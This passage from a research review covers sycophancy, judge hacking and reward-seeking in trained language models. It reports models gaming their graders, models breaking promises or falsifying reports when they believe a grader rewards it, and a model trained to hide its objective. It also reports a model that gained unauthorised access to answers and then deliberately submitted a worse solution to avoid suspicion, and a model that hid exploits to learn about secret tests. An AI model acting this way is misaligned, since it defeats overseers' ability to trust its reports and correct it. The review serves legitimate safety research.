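The gap between paired rubrics averaged 2.95 points and had the same sign for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. Since nearly half of it appeared in the second half of training, a longer run might have widened it further.

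The effect is small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen the values to make it likely. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, including with the rubrics for "intellectual objectivity" and "clinical precision". They therefore claim to have found a possible mechanism, and do not claim to estimate how common accidental sycophancy is in deployed systems. They used one small model, one training algorithm, and a single language model for the screening.

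These runs show that sycophancy toward users doesn't require an evaluator who enjoys flattery or shares the user's opinion. The evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, had no stake in the conversation, and agreement earned higher scores only because of the rubric. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's covariance result predicts this for any evaluator whose scores favour agreement.

The finding applies less directly to claim verifiers, whose verdicts don't depend on the user's opinion. But many rewards combine verdicts on claims with a judgment of the whole answer, such as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' preference bonus, and a rubric for that judgment could still reward agreement with the user.

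### When a cheap judge is good enough

If models picked up every flaw in their judges, training with a weaker judge should reliably produce a worse model. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found no such simple relation. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical tasks, and the largest of these also on legal and financial ones. Each task came with its own rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. An LLM judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of the criteria met, scaled so that a perfect answer earned 1. (The legal and financial tasks used a slightly different scale.)

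The researchers screened 52 judges and selected 12 for training. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, played no part in training. The researchers used them as references to measure each training judge's accuracy and to score the trained models.

Judges that agreed more with the references did not consistently produce better models. The measure of agreement was F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On the full medical test, the 8B model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 and 0.37 after training with GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B agreed more with the references. It scored 0.45 after training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B.

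Averaged over all domains and references, training with Gemma 4 26B came within 0.01 of the best judge and captured 95% of the available improvement. It cost 98.8% less than the estimated cost of grading with the references. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy did less well, with an average gap of 0.027. On the full medical test, the judge chosen this way captured only 46% of the available improvement.

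Training with the weak judge LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of only 0.54 on the hard medical tasks, left the smallest model well below its untrained score. Training with Qwen3 8B also produced scores below the untrained model's, even though Qwen3 8B agreed with the references about as well as Gemma 4 26B did (both had an F1 of about 0.76).

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the two recommended judges after seeing the results and did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds, so small differences may be noise. They also note that they never trained a model with one of the references, so the cost comparison can't show what the more expensive grading would have achieved.

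The researchers' most important caveat is that the reference judges may share biases with the training judges, so a trained model's score could rise because it had learned those biases. Averaging three reference judges from different companies removes only the biases they don't share. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Claude Opus's verdicts and found no errors, but a judge with an error rate of nearly 6% would pass such a check about one time in twenty. The researchers also didn't run a dedicated test for biases that a policy could exploit. The study is therefore good evidence that training with cheap judges can raise the scores that better judges give, but weaker evidence about whether the model's answers become more correct.

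### Approval that rises without accuracy

Two studies of grade-school maths avoid this problem because every question has a known answer that is not given to the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of their answers, in a format that kept accuracy low by limiting their reasoning. In the main experiment, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before training.

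When Zhou rewarded correct final answers and left the rest of the training unchanged, accuracy rose by about three points, and approval did not rise more than accuracy. The judge's reward, rather than the training method, is therefore the likely cause when approval does rise more than accuracy.

Zhou also derives a limit on how far approval can exceed accuracy. Let a be the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and n the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

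approval − accuracy = (1 − a)f − an ≤ 1 − a

At 20% accuracy, the gap between approval and accuracy can reach 80 points, and the observed gap was about 74. When the models reasoned normally and got most answers right, the gap was about 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, where the model already answered 89% of the questions truthfully, approval stayed slightly below accuracy. So a judge's errors are most dangerous where the policy often fails, which in factual writing probably means on obscure subjects.

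Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two smaller models in twelve combinations of policy and judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all eleven combinations for which it was recorded, but none gained more than four points in average accuracy on new problems. In one typical case, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

Here too, a control run used the correct answers as the reward. The larger model gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judge's rewards may not explain that model's lack of progress.

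The more reliably a judge could distinguish right from wrong answers before training, the smaller the increase in the share of wrong answers it accepted. Wang also tested whether the judge's quality or its advantage over the policy determines how quickly that share rises. Twelve combinations were too few to separate the two explanations, and a further test on new judges was inconclusive.

Neither study shows a model adopting its judge's beliefs. The judge could not reliably tell that a particular wrong total was wrong, but it had no prior view that the total was right. This is closer to the persuasion of human raters that Wen and colleagues studied than to repeating a user's opinion.

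### How all of these results can hold

The experiments differ in what the judge could check and in how the researchers measured success.

| Study | What the judge saw | What changed on new questions | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Vance | Question and short answer | The model refused whole kinds of question | Answer key and an audit |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | User's message, answer and general rubric | The model agreed slightly more with users | Separate LLM grader using validity labels |
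| Plesner and colleagues | Task, answer and specific criteria | Average scores mostly rose | Three stronger LLM judges |
| Zhou and Wang | Maths problem and solution | Judges accepted more wrong answers | Correct final answers |

False answers hardly spread in the trivia runs, but in the maths runs, false answers to new problems became more likely to win a judge's approval. The form of the answers probably explains the difference. A trivia answer is a name or a date, so rewarding a false one teaches the model little that it can reuse. A worked solution has features that carry over from problem to problem, and rewarding these can raise approval on other problems too. The trivia runs fit this explanation, because length, also a matter of form, was among the patterns that spread most.

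The findings on judge quality are also compatible. Wang used judges with about 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, some of which were poor at spotting errors, and differences in quality at that level mattered a great deal. Plesner and colleagues mostly selected much larger judges, and their judges had specific criteria to apply. Checking whether an answer mentions a particular warning takes less knowledge than deciding whether a bare answer is true. When their study did include a weak judge, training sometimes failed.

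An average score could also rise while a model stopped answering a whole kind of question. The twelve known former-state capitals made up 1.6% of the training questions. If a test had the same mix, a model that refused all of them would lose half a point on each, or 0.8 points out of 100. That is less than the average gap between Gemma 4 26B and the best judge, which Plesner and colleagues consider a small loss in exchange for cheaper grading.

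Stronger reference judges might not reveal such a loss. In the trivia runs, strict judges from different developers shared many of their wrong rejections. When one judge rejected a right answer on the main question set, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A reference judge with the same tendency would score the model's silence favorably. But models trained with Sonnet as the judge refused none of the capitals they knew, so a much stronger judge need not share this tendency.

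A claim verifier can consult documents, so it is more like the judges with specific criteria than the ones that were given only a maths solution. As with the trivia graders, a policy can avoid a rejection by leaving a fact out. If these results extend to long answers, conformity to a claim verifier would more likely appear as missing facts on certain subjects than as new falsehoods. Researchers would have to count omissions by subject, because a precision score doesn't measure what an answer leaves out.

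## Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader

The models in the trivia runs could learn a judge's habits without having a concept of a judge. A larger model, trained on a lot of text about how AI companies train their products, might instead be reward-seeking. That would make it more like a sycophant, because it would be acting on what someone else wants. The most direct test so far changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour changes too.

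### Why good behaviour is ambiguous

The ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator applies to behaviour in general, not only to answers. A coding assistant that writes a tidy, correct program may be trying to satisfy the user, the company that built it, or an automatic grader that it expects will test the program. Testing the assistant on more tasks can show which only if the user, the company and the grader would evaluate its work differently on some of them, and developers try to build graders whose scores match their own judgements.

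Reading the model's reasoning helps only sometimes. Even when a model writes about its grader, it often moves between so many considerations that nobody can tell which one led to the action. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by how differently the model would behave if it believed its grader rewarded something else.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To change what models believe about their grader, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned them on invented memos, style guides, news articles and academic papers that treat a made-up fact as true. The documents describe what an authority prefers but never show an AI acting on the preference, so the model has no example of that behavior to imitate. They used about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens, for each preference.

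Most of the preferences were between equally correct Python styles, such as building a list with a compact "comprehension" or a loop, using single or double quotes, and handling errors gracefully or failing at once. The documents attributed these preferences to four authorities: a grader that OpenAI supposedly uses to train coding models, the worldwide community of people who code with AI, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control.

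Changing one authority's preference was not enough. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. A model that wants to help users could likewise infer users' preferences from the grader's, and would then look like a reward-seeker. The final design therefore gives two authorities opposing preferences and trains a second copy of the model with those preferences swapped.

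Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the grader gap as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

- f is a feature of the output, such as comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite, such as loops.
- G is the grader and D is the opposing authority.
- rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the feature appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers ¬f.
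- rate_f(G_¬f, D_f) is how often it appears in the work of the copy with the reverse beliefs.

With invented rates for a contest between the grader and users, the formula gives:

| Model | Comprehensions if the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions if the preferences are swapped | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Leans toward users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
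| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Gives both equal weight | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The last two rows show that the gap measures only the grader's influence relative to a rival's, so a model that is highly sycophantic toward everybody can score zero.

Percentage points also understate changes near the ends of the scale. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate into log-odds, the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate, before subtracting. On this scale, the model in the first row has a gap of 2.2. A model that goes from 90% to 99% has a gap of 2.4, although its rate rises by only nine points.

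### The grader gap grows during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The researchers then scored the style of the code the copies wrote in 14 kinds of task.

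Averaged over the tasks, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the three other authorities between the earliest and latest checkpoints, with an estimated probability of nearly 100% in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, though users' influence probably rose slightly relative to that of EU law. The grader's gains were clearest in short Python exercises. The evidence was mixed in ordinary multi-step programming tasks, and the grader's lead over users probably shrank in coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

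Better recall of the documents doesn't seem to explain the rise, even though later checkpoints mentioned the invented preferences more often in their reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew, although very few answers from the earliest checkpoint passed this filter. Longer reasoning didn't explain the growth either, because it also appeared among answers with similar amounts of reasoning.

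In many cases, the model may never have weighed the grader's preferences against users' preferences, because only the grader came to mind while it was coding. In their written reasoning, the checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, which almost never came up. When asked directly, the same checkpoints could usually say what the other authority wanted. Failing to consider users in this way still counts as reward-seeking under the definition, but it is a weaker form than deciding to disregard them.

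The promise experiment involved a more serious conflict, between honesty and finishing a task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it held the reverse beliefs. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

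Even in this experiment, the documents changed more than one belief. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint had before training on the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that thousands of texts about honesty made both copies more honest in general. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

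Training that rewards cheating also widened the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks that they could pass by tampering with the tests. For comprehensions, the mean gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Against users alone, it rose from 29 to 83 points and from 0 to 7, respectively. The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than a few ways of doing it.

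### Three models trained to please different authorities

A measurement that favoured the grader whatever the model would be worthless. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues built one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Each began as gpt-oss-120b and went through the same steps:

1. The model worked in a simulated workspace where the three authorities made incompatible requests. For instance, one might want strict checks on input while another wanted bad input skipped silently. A system prompt told the model whom to favour.
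2. The researchers kept only the runs in which its final action matched that authority's request.
3. The model rewrote its reasoning in those runs, removing the instruction and presenting the authority's satisfaction as its own goal.
4. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on the rewritten runs, using about 34 million tokens for each authority.

The models learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. Before giving them any documents about style, the researchers asked each model whom it optimised for and observed how it acted in 54 new conflicts.

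| Model trained to please | Named that authority when asked | Acted on that authority's request |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 99% | 67% |
| Users | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

The grader gap can be computed for any authority, so the researchers also computed it for users and for leadership. On the short Python exercises, the gaps showed that each model favoured the authority it had learned to please. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the model trained to please the grader used them 81 points more often if the grader preferred them than if users did. The other two style features gave the same result. None of these features had appeared in the training conflicts, so the models had learned more than a list of one authority's tastes. One copy of the leadership model reasoned that it wanted to "make Sam Altman proud", and then wrote code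 that handled errors carefully.

In the three other kinds of coding task, the grader and leadership models still favoured their own authorities. The users' model favoured users over OpenAI's leadership and EU law on average, but slightly favoured the grader over users.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the users' model's remaining lean toward the grader to the model itself, not to the measurement. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader in all four kinds of task, and training moved it toward users in each, but not always far enough to make it side with them. OpenAI had also trained it to rank company policy above users' requests, and earlier versions of the users' model cited this ranking when they failed to side with users. In preliminary runs, more varied training data reduced the remaining lean.

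This explanation is plausible, but one part of it, the researchers' claim that the users' model had learned its role least well, is weaker than it looks. The model's self-reports support the claim, but in the new conflicts it acted on its authority's requests at least as often as the other two models did.

A check of the models' memory produced the result closest to factual conformity. The researchers had trained a copy of the leadership model on documents in which EU law preferred comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership preferred loops. When asked which style each authority preferred, the copy was right about the leadership 99% of the time and about EU law 31%. In 18% of its answers about EU law, it recalled both preferences correctly, reasoned about what the leadership would want, and gave the leadership's style as the answer. In another 33%, it claimed outright that EU law preferred loops.

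When the researchers trained the leadership model only on the documents about EU law, its recall was perfect, so those documents were not too hard to learn. A model trained to please an authority thus misreported a fact it could recall, even though the question was not about that authority. However, the fact was an invented one about coding style, and the model had learned its goal from examples written to instil it.

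### Separable, or only trained apart?

The results from these three models show that pleasing users and pleasing graders differ in a limited sense. A language model can tell users and graders apart, and training can strengthen its tendency to please one over the other. If a model could learn only a single disposition to please whoever judges it, the users' model and the grader's model would have responded alike to the same documents.

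These experiments don't show that the two tendencies develop separately in ordinary training. In every training example, the authorities disagreed and the training favored one of them, so the models were trained directly on the distinction. In RLHF, by contrast, the user's approval and the reward tend to rise together, and few examples would train a model to care about one without the other.

The results would also look much the same if the models were all generally eager to please. For each model, Højmark and colleagues report only the contests that involve its own favoured authority. These show that the model trained to please the grader came to give the grader more weight relative to users, but it would take a contest between users and EU law to show whether the model had also become more responsive to users.

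Belief transfer blurs the distinction further. In the early trials with a single set of documents, the models changed their style by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, because each model inferred its own authority's preferences from those of the one described. Two models that defer to different authorities can therefore behave identically until those authorities disagree. Similarly, a model may repeat a verifier's preference to please the user, having inferred that the user would share it.

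The o3 run is more informative about how the tendencies develop, because OpenAI didn't design it to separate them. Reinforcement learning on capabilities raised the grader's influence much more than it changed the balance between users and the other authorities. Users gained only slightly in influence relative to EU law, a control the researchers chose because they expected it to matter little. If training had mainly strengthened a general tendency to please, that gain should have been clear. This is moderate evidence, from a single run, that a model can become more responsive to its grader without becoming much more responsive to users.

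Neither result concerns sycophancy in the usual sense. The documents describe the punctuation preferences of a worldwide community of users, not an opinion that one person has just stated, and none of the evaluations checked whether a model agrees with a user's false claim. A more direct experiment would train a model to flatter people in conversations that never mention a grader, then measure the grader's influence over EU law before and after. If flattery and conformity to graders share a cause, that influence should rise. The reverse experiment would give ordinary sycophancy tests to the early and late o3 checkpoints.

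### Errors a model has only read about

In 2025, Anthropic held an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit mistakes in the reward models used for RLHF. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt that model from Llama 3.3 70B with the original documents.

The documents describe 52 supposed biases of reward models, most of them absurd. According to the documents, reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate and health advice lower scores for suggesting a doctor. After Llama had learned these claims, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled several answers to each of many prompts and counted the biases that each answer exploited. They then trained Llama with DPO to prefer answers with high counts over those with low counts. The training covered 46 biases; the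 researchers held out five others and removed examples in which a classifier found that those five applied.

DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more. The preference data contained no deliberate examples of the held-out biases, so the model had to rely on training text that described them. It had learned to do what it believed reward models score highly, not just to repeat the behaviors favored in the preference data.

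In the lighthouse example, the policy could discover the verifier's error only by trial. A model like Llama could instead learn about a grader's mistake from a research paper or an online discussion and exploit it on the first attempt. If published audits describe which claims a verifier tends to reject, a reward-seeking policy could omit those claims before the verifier had ever penalised it for making one.

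However, the generalisation depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than before this training. They suggest that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, so the model learned to ignore those biases. This flaw would have mattered less with DPO, because neither answer in a pair would have shown the held-out bias.

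Another experiment tested whether a preference's influence on the model depended on who held it. A news article in the prompt described a new preference and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. In the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, the extra influence of reward models over other sources grew by 11 percentage points during training. In the Llama version it grew only a little, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. Llama may therefore have learned to apply the oddities described in its documents more than to satisfy reward models in general.

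Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model to hide its objective. Hiding it is one of the 52 supposed biases, since the documents describe reward models as punishing any admission of flaws in RLHF. Before this stage, an automated interrogator often got the model to confess. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the interrogator knew the biases in advance. Questioning a model about its grader may therefore reveal nothing if the model was rewarded in training for staying silent on the subject.

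Like the three authority-pleasing models, this model was deliberately given its goal. Llama generated much of the training data under a system prompt telling it to maximise the reward model's score, and the score directly counted exploited biases. The experiment shows what a reward-seeking model could do if it knew its grader's errors, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

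### Grader awareness in frontier training

Some developers and evaluators have found signs of the same thing in models that nobody trained to show it. Højmark and colleagues collect several of these findings. Most of them concern a model's awareness of a grader and don't show that the model obeys it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, reports that early training snapshots speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to suit. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In those episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading, so reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed these signs.

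The June card for Claude Fable 5 goes further and reports a test of whether the model's internal representation of a grader affects its behaviour. The model's internal activity distinguished training environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. The card describes most of the changes as superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic and presentational habits that graders encourage. Suppressing grader awareness therefore affected roughly the same kind of behaviour as the documents about quotes and loops did.

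Other cases are more striking but harder to generalise from. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. The model's rate of detected cheating was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in that test setup.

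In tests designed to elicit open discussion of graders, the o3 checkpoints also reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at one in 39–42%. When asked for a random odd number, one late checkpoint answered 4 after noticing stray text that described a grader rewarding even numbers.

In the o3 and METR cases, the models could expect a program to check their work, and sometimes they could look for the program. A policy trained on a claim verifier has no access to the verifier. It could still guess that something checks its facts, but would have to work out from general knowledge which true claims the verifier is likely to reject.

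### When the model recognises the test

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far less work than changing the model's beliefs through fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues tried this too, on the same o3 checkpoints. Both checkpoints they compared leaned toward the stated grader, but the gaps didn't grow consistently from the early checkpoint to the late one. When the preferences were in the system message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

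They think the most likely reason is that the late checkpoint reasoned more about what the test was for. The results can also be unstable. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, leaned toward the grader by 19 points against one rival and 40 against another when the preferences were in the user's message. Adding a short label that hinted at a hidden bug changed these figures to −9 and −5. In one transcript, the model's reasoning considered whether the grader's preference was a trap. A model that recognises a test of reward-seeking may side with users because it believes the real grader rewards this.

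Beliefs learned from documents seem to avoid this problem for now. Højmark and colleagues used other language models to scan about 80,000 answers for suspicion that someone had planted the information. After checking the flagged answers by hand, they confirmed one case, from a model trained to cheat. The scan could detect only suspicions that a model wrote down. The researchers doubt that teaching beliefs through documents will keep working on more capable models, which may notice that they have learned something false.

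Preferring the documents because they show reward-seeking rising over the run also involves circular reasoning. Højmark and colleagues expected the rise, since a model that tracks its grader earns more reward, and they count the prompts' failure to show it against the prompts. Results from the authority-pleasing models and Redwood's models are independent reasons to trust the documents, but the o3 trend can't confirm both the expectation and the method.

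### From coding style to facts

None of these experiments gave a model a false belief about which facts its grader accepts. They tested style, which was a good choice for a first measurement because neither option is right. With facts, a belief about the grader can change what the model believes is true. If thousands of documents state that a grader accepts 1961 as the year the lighthouse received electric light, a model may conclude that 1961 is correct. It would then repeat the year sincerely, and giving users the opposite preference would not solve this problem.

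The promise experiment avoids this difficulty because the promise was clear whichever documents the model had read. But the experiment tested whether a model would deceive someone to finish a task, and a model that does so might still report the date of a lighthouse accurately.

A better test for facts would vary a rule about the grader and leave the facts out of the documents. One could take a model that had learned to refuse questions about former states, as in Yue and Vance, and teach one copy that its grader now accepts correct answers and another that it still rejects them. The experiment would also need contrasting preferences for users, as in the coding experiments. Both copies should keep refusing if the model had only inherited a habit, but the first should start naming the states' capitals again if the model had withheld them because it expected the grader to reject them.

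## Prompt experiments and internal measurements of deference to users and other sources

Højmark and colleagues had to retrain their models to tell whose preferences the models followed. Prompt experiments are easier to run because they leave the model unchanged. They put a false claim in the prompt and vary who makes it. If a model follows a professor or a program as readily as it follows the user, deference to the user may be one case of a more general tendency to defer.

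### Who makes the false claim

Shapira and colleagues ran this test on two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and each model could answer its questions correctly without the claim. To make the false claim tempting, the researchers endorsed the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated as most likely. They attributed the claim to one of these sources:

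- the user ("I believe the answer is C")
- a friend or another person without credentials
- a professor or other expert
- a textbook or similar reference work
- several independent sources that agree
- a lookup tool that the model itself calls

Credible sources influenced the models far more than the user did, and the lookup tool was among the most influential. An uncredentialed third party influenced them less than the user did. Most models followed the tool's answer nearly as often when the user reported it as when the tool gave it directly, so the answer's influence came mainly from the claim that a lookup had produced it. Models also followed an unnamed source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%).

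In another test, the user and a more credible source, such as a university professor, endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When a model changed its answer, it switched to the external source's answer more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This shows that models don't always favor the user's opinion. But because the professor had a credential and the user offered only a belief, it doesn't show how a model would choose between a user and a source with equal support.

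### Evidence or approval

Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the useful process by which a model revises its answer when the prompt contains new information. On this view, the model gives the user's opinion too much weight as evidence and need not be trying to please anyone.

If models agree in order to please the user, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. To test this, the researchers told the models either that the user would read the answer and might respond, or that only a private factual grader would see it. The user's false claim affected their answers about equally in both cases. The models could distinguish the two cases, since they answered questions about the difference correctly and used it in a separate game where the best move depended on who would see the response.

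Both versions of the prompt also told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. The test is therefore good evidence that deference doesn't require an audience, but training on human approval could still have created a habit that persists without one. The private grader expressed no opinion, so the test doesn't show whether a model would change its answer to match a grader's false belief.

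The in-context account also predicts that models which resist users will resist good sources. On half of the questions in this comparison, the model had first answered wrong and the added claim endorsed the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a reliable source suggested the answer, they adopted it 27% and 98% of the time, respectively. Differences in confidence could explain this, because a model that is surer of its answers will resist suggestions from anyone. But when system prompts warned a model only about agreeing with users, that model also became less responsive to reliable sources.

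*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects without new information and whether it corrects a wrong answer when given relevant evidence. A single score for stubbornness would reward a model for keeping its answer in both cases.

It would count against the in-context account if users swayed a model when equally well-supported sources did not, or if the model sided with users over better-supported sources. So would an intervention that removed deference to users but left updating from other sources intact. The first result has partly been observed, since a bare claim from the user has more influence than the same claim from a stranger.

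Another result in the same study fits the account poorly. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were also tested with users who expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", which is no evidence about a science question. Llama deferred to these wishes 58% of the time, about as often as it did to stated beliefs and doubts. Qwen deferred to wishes 74% of the time, compared with 51% for beliefs and doubts. This looks more like seeking approval than updating on evidence. It could also be a simpler effect of mentioning an option, since Yao and colleagues found that this can change a model's answer even without an endorsement.

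### Weights that support both kinds of deference

To find out whether the two behaviours share internal mechanisms, Shapira and colleagues looked for weights in the smaller models that supported sycophancy. They scored weights by estimating how much less likely each sycophantic answer would become if a given weight were set to zero. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

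The selection used only examples of users influencing the model. On new questions with the same wording, Llama then deferred 38% of the time instead of 57%, and Qwen 29% instead of 51%. Scores on most general tests barely changed, but the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved the answer in the direction it suggested.

| Model and claim | User, before | User, after | Reliable source, before | Reliable source, after |
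|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Llama, endorses the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Llama, doubts a right answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 4.24 | 3.68 |
| Qwen, endorses a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Qwen, endorses the right answer | 19.06 | 13.29 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Qwen, doubts a right answer | 14.05 | 8.53 | 22.61 | 13.43 |

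In each row, the effects of a reliable source and a user shrank by roughly the same proportion. In Llama, the intervention weakened the effect of helpful corrections more than that of harmful suggestions.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The new set shared 39% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Weights chosen for recalling facts shared about 1% with the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples reproduced 85% of the weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so the two behaviours overlap substantially but are not identical.

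The intervention had no consistent effect on two other forms of sycophancy, excessive praise for a user's work and excessive validation in personal advice. A shared mechanism for following factual claims therefore doesn't extend to everything people call sycophancy.

### When a program says the answer is wrong

A claim verifier mostly objects to answers and doesn't propose its own. In the closest condition in Shapira and colleagues' study, a reliable source doubts a right answer. One of these sources was a factual tool that returned a message saying a given option was not correct. As the table shows, such sources moved both models more than a doubting user did. However, the researchers pooled the tool with professors, textbooks and other sources, many of which the prompts described as accurate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of an objection from a program.

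*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) compared people with programs as peers rather than checkers. The study showed twelve open-weight models the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled, 17.4% when they were labeled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labeled as human. The rates for unlabeled and human-labeled participants were not clearly different.

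These results do not establish that models trust programs more than people, because the prompt also told each model that it was an AI assistant, which put the AI peers in its own group. Models from other families followed GPT peers only 6.9% of the time, less often than they followed human peers. Even when the groups were arbitrarily divided into blue and green, models followed their own group 16.4% of the time and the other group 4.2% of the time. A group's colour is not evidence of its credibility, so this result also counts against the view that models simply weigh sources by credibility. Most of these group effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

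Other studies give rates for objections or suggestions from a single kind of source:

- Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, had students mention possible answers to five OpenAI models. GPT-4o switched to an answer the student mentioned on 4.4% of questions, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano on 18.8%.
- *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) used "Are you sure?" as an automated correction step. GPT-5.2 changed 20% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but that is only four cases out of 20. Models that the study classed as compliant changed none.
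- *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models check their own work. Over repeated rounds, they spoiled more correct answers than they repaired wrong ones.

These rates can't be ranked against each other. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven frontier models and found that wording alone can change how the models rank. The models that gave way most to a line asserting the opposite answer were not generally those that gave way most to a line that only challenged them. Counts of changed answers can also be wrong. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used an LLM judge to score answers after pushback and compared a sample of the scores with a person's readings. In 14 cases the judge marked as incorrect an answer that the person had read as correct,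 so some apparent capitulations were the judge's mistakes.

None of the rates above comes from a matched test, which would present the same objection to the same correct answers, attributed once to a user and once to an automatic checker, with equal stated accuracy. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) study a closely related problem, the vulnerability of workflows in which one model critiques another's work and may do so deceptively. This matters for agents that revise their answers after reading a verifier's report.

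### Directions inside the model

Behaviour can look the same for different internal reasons, so some researchers measure a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each layer, the activations for a word or part of a word form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear direction for a behaviour is a line in that space along which the points tend to move when the behaviour is present. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages:

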